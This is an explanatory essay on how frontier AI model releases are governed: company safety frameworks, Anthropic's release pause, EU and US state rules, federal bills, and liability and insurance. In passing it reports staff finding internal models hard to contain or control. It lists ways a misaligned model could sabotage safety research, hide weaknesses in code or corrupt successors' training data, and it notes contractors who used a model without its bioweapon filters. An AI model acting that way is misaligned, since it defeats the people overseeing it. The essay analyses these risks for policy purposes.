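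But a small release limits the risk only if the developer can keep it small. Waymo always knows which of its cars are on the road, but Anthropic learned from an outside tip that April that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without its filters against biological weapons, and the company's own monitoring had not flagged it. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had stolen the model's parameters or reached customer data.

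By August, Anthropic also had a model, which it calls "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Staff use it heavily for coding and other work. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explains that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. It did not say that Model 2 was too dangerous for the public.

Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In a test of finding the cause of difficult problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its clearest tests no longer measure improvements.

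Anthropic staged the release of Model 2 inside the company, reviewing the risks and trying the model in places with better controls before staff could use it widely. This review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the people involved. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. thezvi suggests that the main review should perhaps come at this point, since internal use may be the most dangerous step.

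Anthropic has since come closer to requiring outside review. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the requirement for outside review applies to reports that cover a model above the threshold, so it is unclear whether a finding about future models triggers it.

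### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. They stayed closer to the original if-then form.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

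OpenAI had to apply these levels to its model Astra in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In 2025, a similar doubt about another model's biology capabilities had led OpenAI to add safeguards and release it. The doubt about Astra also led to a delay, which is closer to the view that release should wait. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model in the series, is now public.

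Google DeepMind relies most explicitly on safety cases. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case that the company judges adequate before public release. The same requirement also applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

A safety case can affect a release only if the decision-makers use it. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether it had informed the company's decision to release the model. A safety case written after the decision might still reveal weaknesses, but it would not show that anyone had been prepared to hold the model back. Anthropic's policy is clearer on this because it names the people who approve each report, although Anthropic can also release a model between reports.

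### Staff doubts in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

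OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices like these, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back.

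The policy did not clearly require this pause. Critics had feared that, without a binding promise, Anthropic would keep releasing models regardless of the danger. So far it has not done so, but it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

A pause in general release also leaves much of the risk in place if staff keep using the model to build the next one. Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe in eight ways, six of which can begin with its own staff's use of the model. For example, the model could do poor work on safety research without anyone noticing, hide weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Pausing public release would prevent none of these six while that internal use continues.

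## What laws and bills require before a frontier model is released

Anthropic's pause is voluntary. A law can give the release decision to someone other than the developer, or at least make the developer explain it. When nobody can estimate a model's risk, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but can be released if the government must show that it is dangerous.

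In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. Congress then required companies to send safety data to the FDA before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after a set period unless the agency objected. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA must also refuse a drug if it has "insufficient information" to decide whether the drug is safe. No European or American law on frontier models contains such a rule.

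### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or humans losing control of it. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

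Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually levels of capability, and explains why the risk is acceptable below a certain tier. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it sends its reasons to the Commission's AI Office.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of biological skills, and the company has set its limit at 80. The model passes if the test could understate its ability by 15 points, but fails if the test could understate it by 30. Greater uncertainty therefore makes release harder, which is a strength of the code. But the company chooses the limit and estimates the error, and nobody knows how many attacks would result from releasing a model that scores 80.

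The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. Since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework with their own risk thresholds, summarise their risk assessment when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company breaks its own framework, but it can't stop a release. A developer could publish a statement that it cannot estimate a model's risk and still release the model, as long as its framework allowed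 that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Illinois has passed a similar law.

Both states had considered going further. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. So would the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. Vehicle safety standards also use the phrase "unreasonable risk", but carmakers have had years to work out what it requires. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

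The definition of a catastrophe also limits what developers must assess. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count only harm from a "single incident". In California, that incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, those deaths would not meet the definition.

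On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Federal control without a statute

The US government already decides whether some models can be released. In June 2026 it used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and received permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress.

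Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports that the administration regularly blocks releases using criteria it hasn't specified. So developers can't know what evidence would be enough, and the public can't tell how much safety an approval implies. The administration can at least act before a catastrophe, which California's law doesn't allow the state to do.

### The three federal proposals

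Members of Congress want to write into law the government's power to block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would do this. Each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and create a system of evaluations. None would override stronger state laws.

None of the three proposals is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly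 have to reintroduce theirs.

| Law or proposal | Who decides on release | Standard | Who has to prove it | If nobody can estimate the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer; the Commission can step in later | The developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | The developer, in a written report | A wider margin, or no release |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer | The developer's published framework | The state, if it alleges a violation | The release can go ahead |
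| FRONTIER (July text) | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Secretary, to defend an order | The release can usually go ahead |
| MONITOR | The regulator | The conditions for approval | The developer, to obtain approval | No release, unless the regulator accepts weaker evidence |
| SAFE | The developer, but the Secretary can block | Government safety standards | The developer, to meet the standards | Depends on the standards; officials could also limit capability growth |

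The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised in part, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the expected-value rule. If a model's benefits were worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 5%. A model with a 4% chance would therefore pass, though many people would find that risk appalling. If honest estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

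The bill also counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a verifier could approve a model without considering a danger that nobody had imagined.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding but would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it. Uncertainty about a model's safety could therefore justify a halt of several weeks, but a longer one would require evidence of danger. This resembles the 1938 drug law, under which the government had to object to keep a drug off the market.

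Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This objection is strong because a regulator often has the least evidence about a model when it is new.

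Like the 1962 drug law, Schiff's MONITOR bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification. How strict the bill would be depends on what evidence the regulator demanded. Aviation authorities, for example, approve aircraft without a measured failure rate for the software.

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as public use. This would address the risks of internal use, which a pause in public release would not. Officials could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

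Regulators can enforce a limit on growth without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, much as a university can limit its shuttles to 8 mph. Officials would have to choose the limit by judgement, because nobody can calculate an equivalent of the shuttle's stopping distance for AI capabilities. The Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

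### What lawmakers could copy from cars and medicines

Lawmakers could now copy much of the legal procedures used to approve vehicles through safety cases or medicines through trials, but they would lack some of the evidence those procedures depend on.

| Feature | Could lawmakers copy it now? |
|---|---|
| The developer applies and waits for a decision | Yes |
| Assessors see unpublished evidence and can order tests | Yes |
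| Developers report incidents, and regulators can withdraw approval | Yes, though withdrawal works poorly once others have copies of the model |
| Release begins with a small group | Yes, if the developer can control access |
| Regulators judge a safety case | Partly; assessors do not agree on what makes one good enough |
| A randomised trial measures the harm | Only for frequent harms and for some steps towards rare ones |
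| The risk of catastrophe must be below a set number | No; nobody can show that a model meets it |

A drug trial compares people who take the drug with people who don't, but an AI-caused pandemic would make both groups ill. Researchers can instead give some novices access to a model and test whether it helps them with laboratory work. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 14 points better, so the trial can't show whether the model helped. A larger trial could, but it wouldn't show how many people would attempt an attack.

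The FDA's rule on insufficient information would be easy to write into law. If regulators applied it strictly to catastrophic harm, it would probably block every new frontier model, because developers have no equivalent of a drug trial to supply the missing information. Lawmakers may want that result if they think the possible losses are large enough. If they don't want it, they need to state what weaker evidence a regulator may accept. Otherwise, officials will have to decide that themselves, under pressure from companies waiting to release their models.

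Regulators also need money for staff and tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million, which is too small for systematic assessment, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. If five developers each released four models a year, CAISI would have at most $750,000 to assess each one. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year (*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026).

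Supporters of private verification argue that licensed firms would develop better methods. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* opposes simply paying CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that no independent market for such checks exists either, so the government has to provide them first. Starting with the government seems safer for deciding whether to block a model. A private verifier that depends on a handful of developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and the July bill's conflict-of-interest rules could reduce but not remove that pressure.

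### Liability and insurance instead of approval

Some people would let developers release models without permission and make them pay for any harm the models cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company often knows more about its product than a regulator does, and having to pay for accidents gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Useful models would also reach people sooner, since nobody would have to agree on an estimate of the risk first.

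A negligence rule requires victims to show that the developer took too little care, while strict liability requires them to show only that the model caused the harm. Negligence is difficult to prove when nobody agrees on what good care involves. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers.

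Shavell also identified the main weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A new safeguard would cut the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and would cost $300 million. For society, the safeguard is worth

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

but it saves the developer only

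0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

in expected payments. A developer that considered only its own costs would leave the safeguard out. For a $1 billion accident, the smallest property loss that these laws treat as catastrophic, the same developer could pay in full and would have the right incentive.

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safeguards. But insurers have to set a price, and if the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair annual premium could be from $1 million to $100 million. Insurers may refuse to offer such a policy, in which case a law requiring it would in effect ban release.

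Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators buy insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it. Together these provide about $16 billion, far less than the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government has put at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion). American operators also need a licence, so insurance only supplements prior approval.

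The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for liability to account for losses larger than a developer could pay in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a model caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example above, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the possible loss. If there were 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, adding $9 billion to the damages for each accident would cover that amount. If there were 1,000, adding $900 million would be enough. A court would have to estimate that ratio with very little data, and the method fails if the first accident is the catastrophe.

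The people who check a model can also escape liability. Under the July FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had merely been careless would pay them nothing. This protection might persuade firms to become verifiers. The regulator could still revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.
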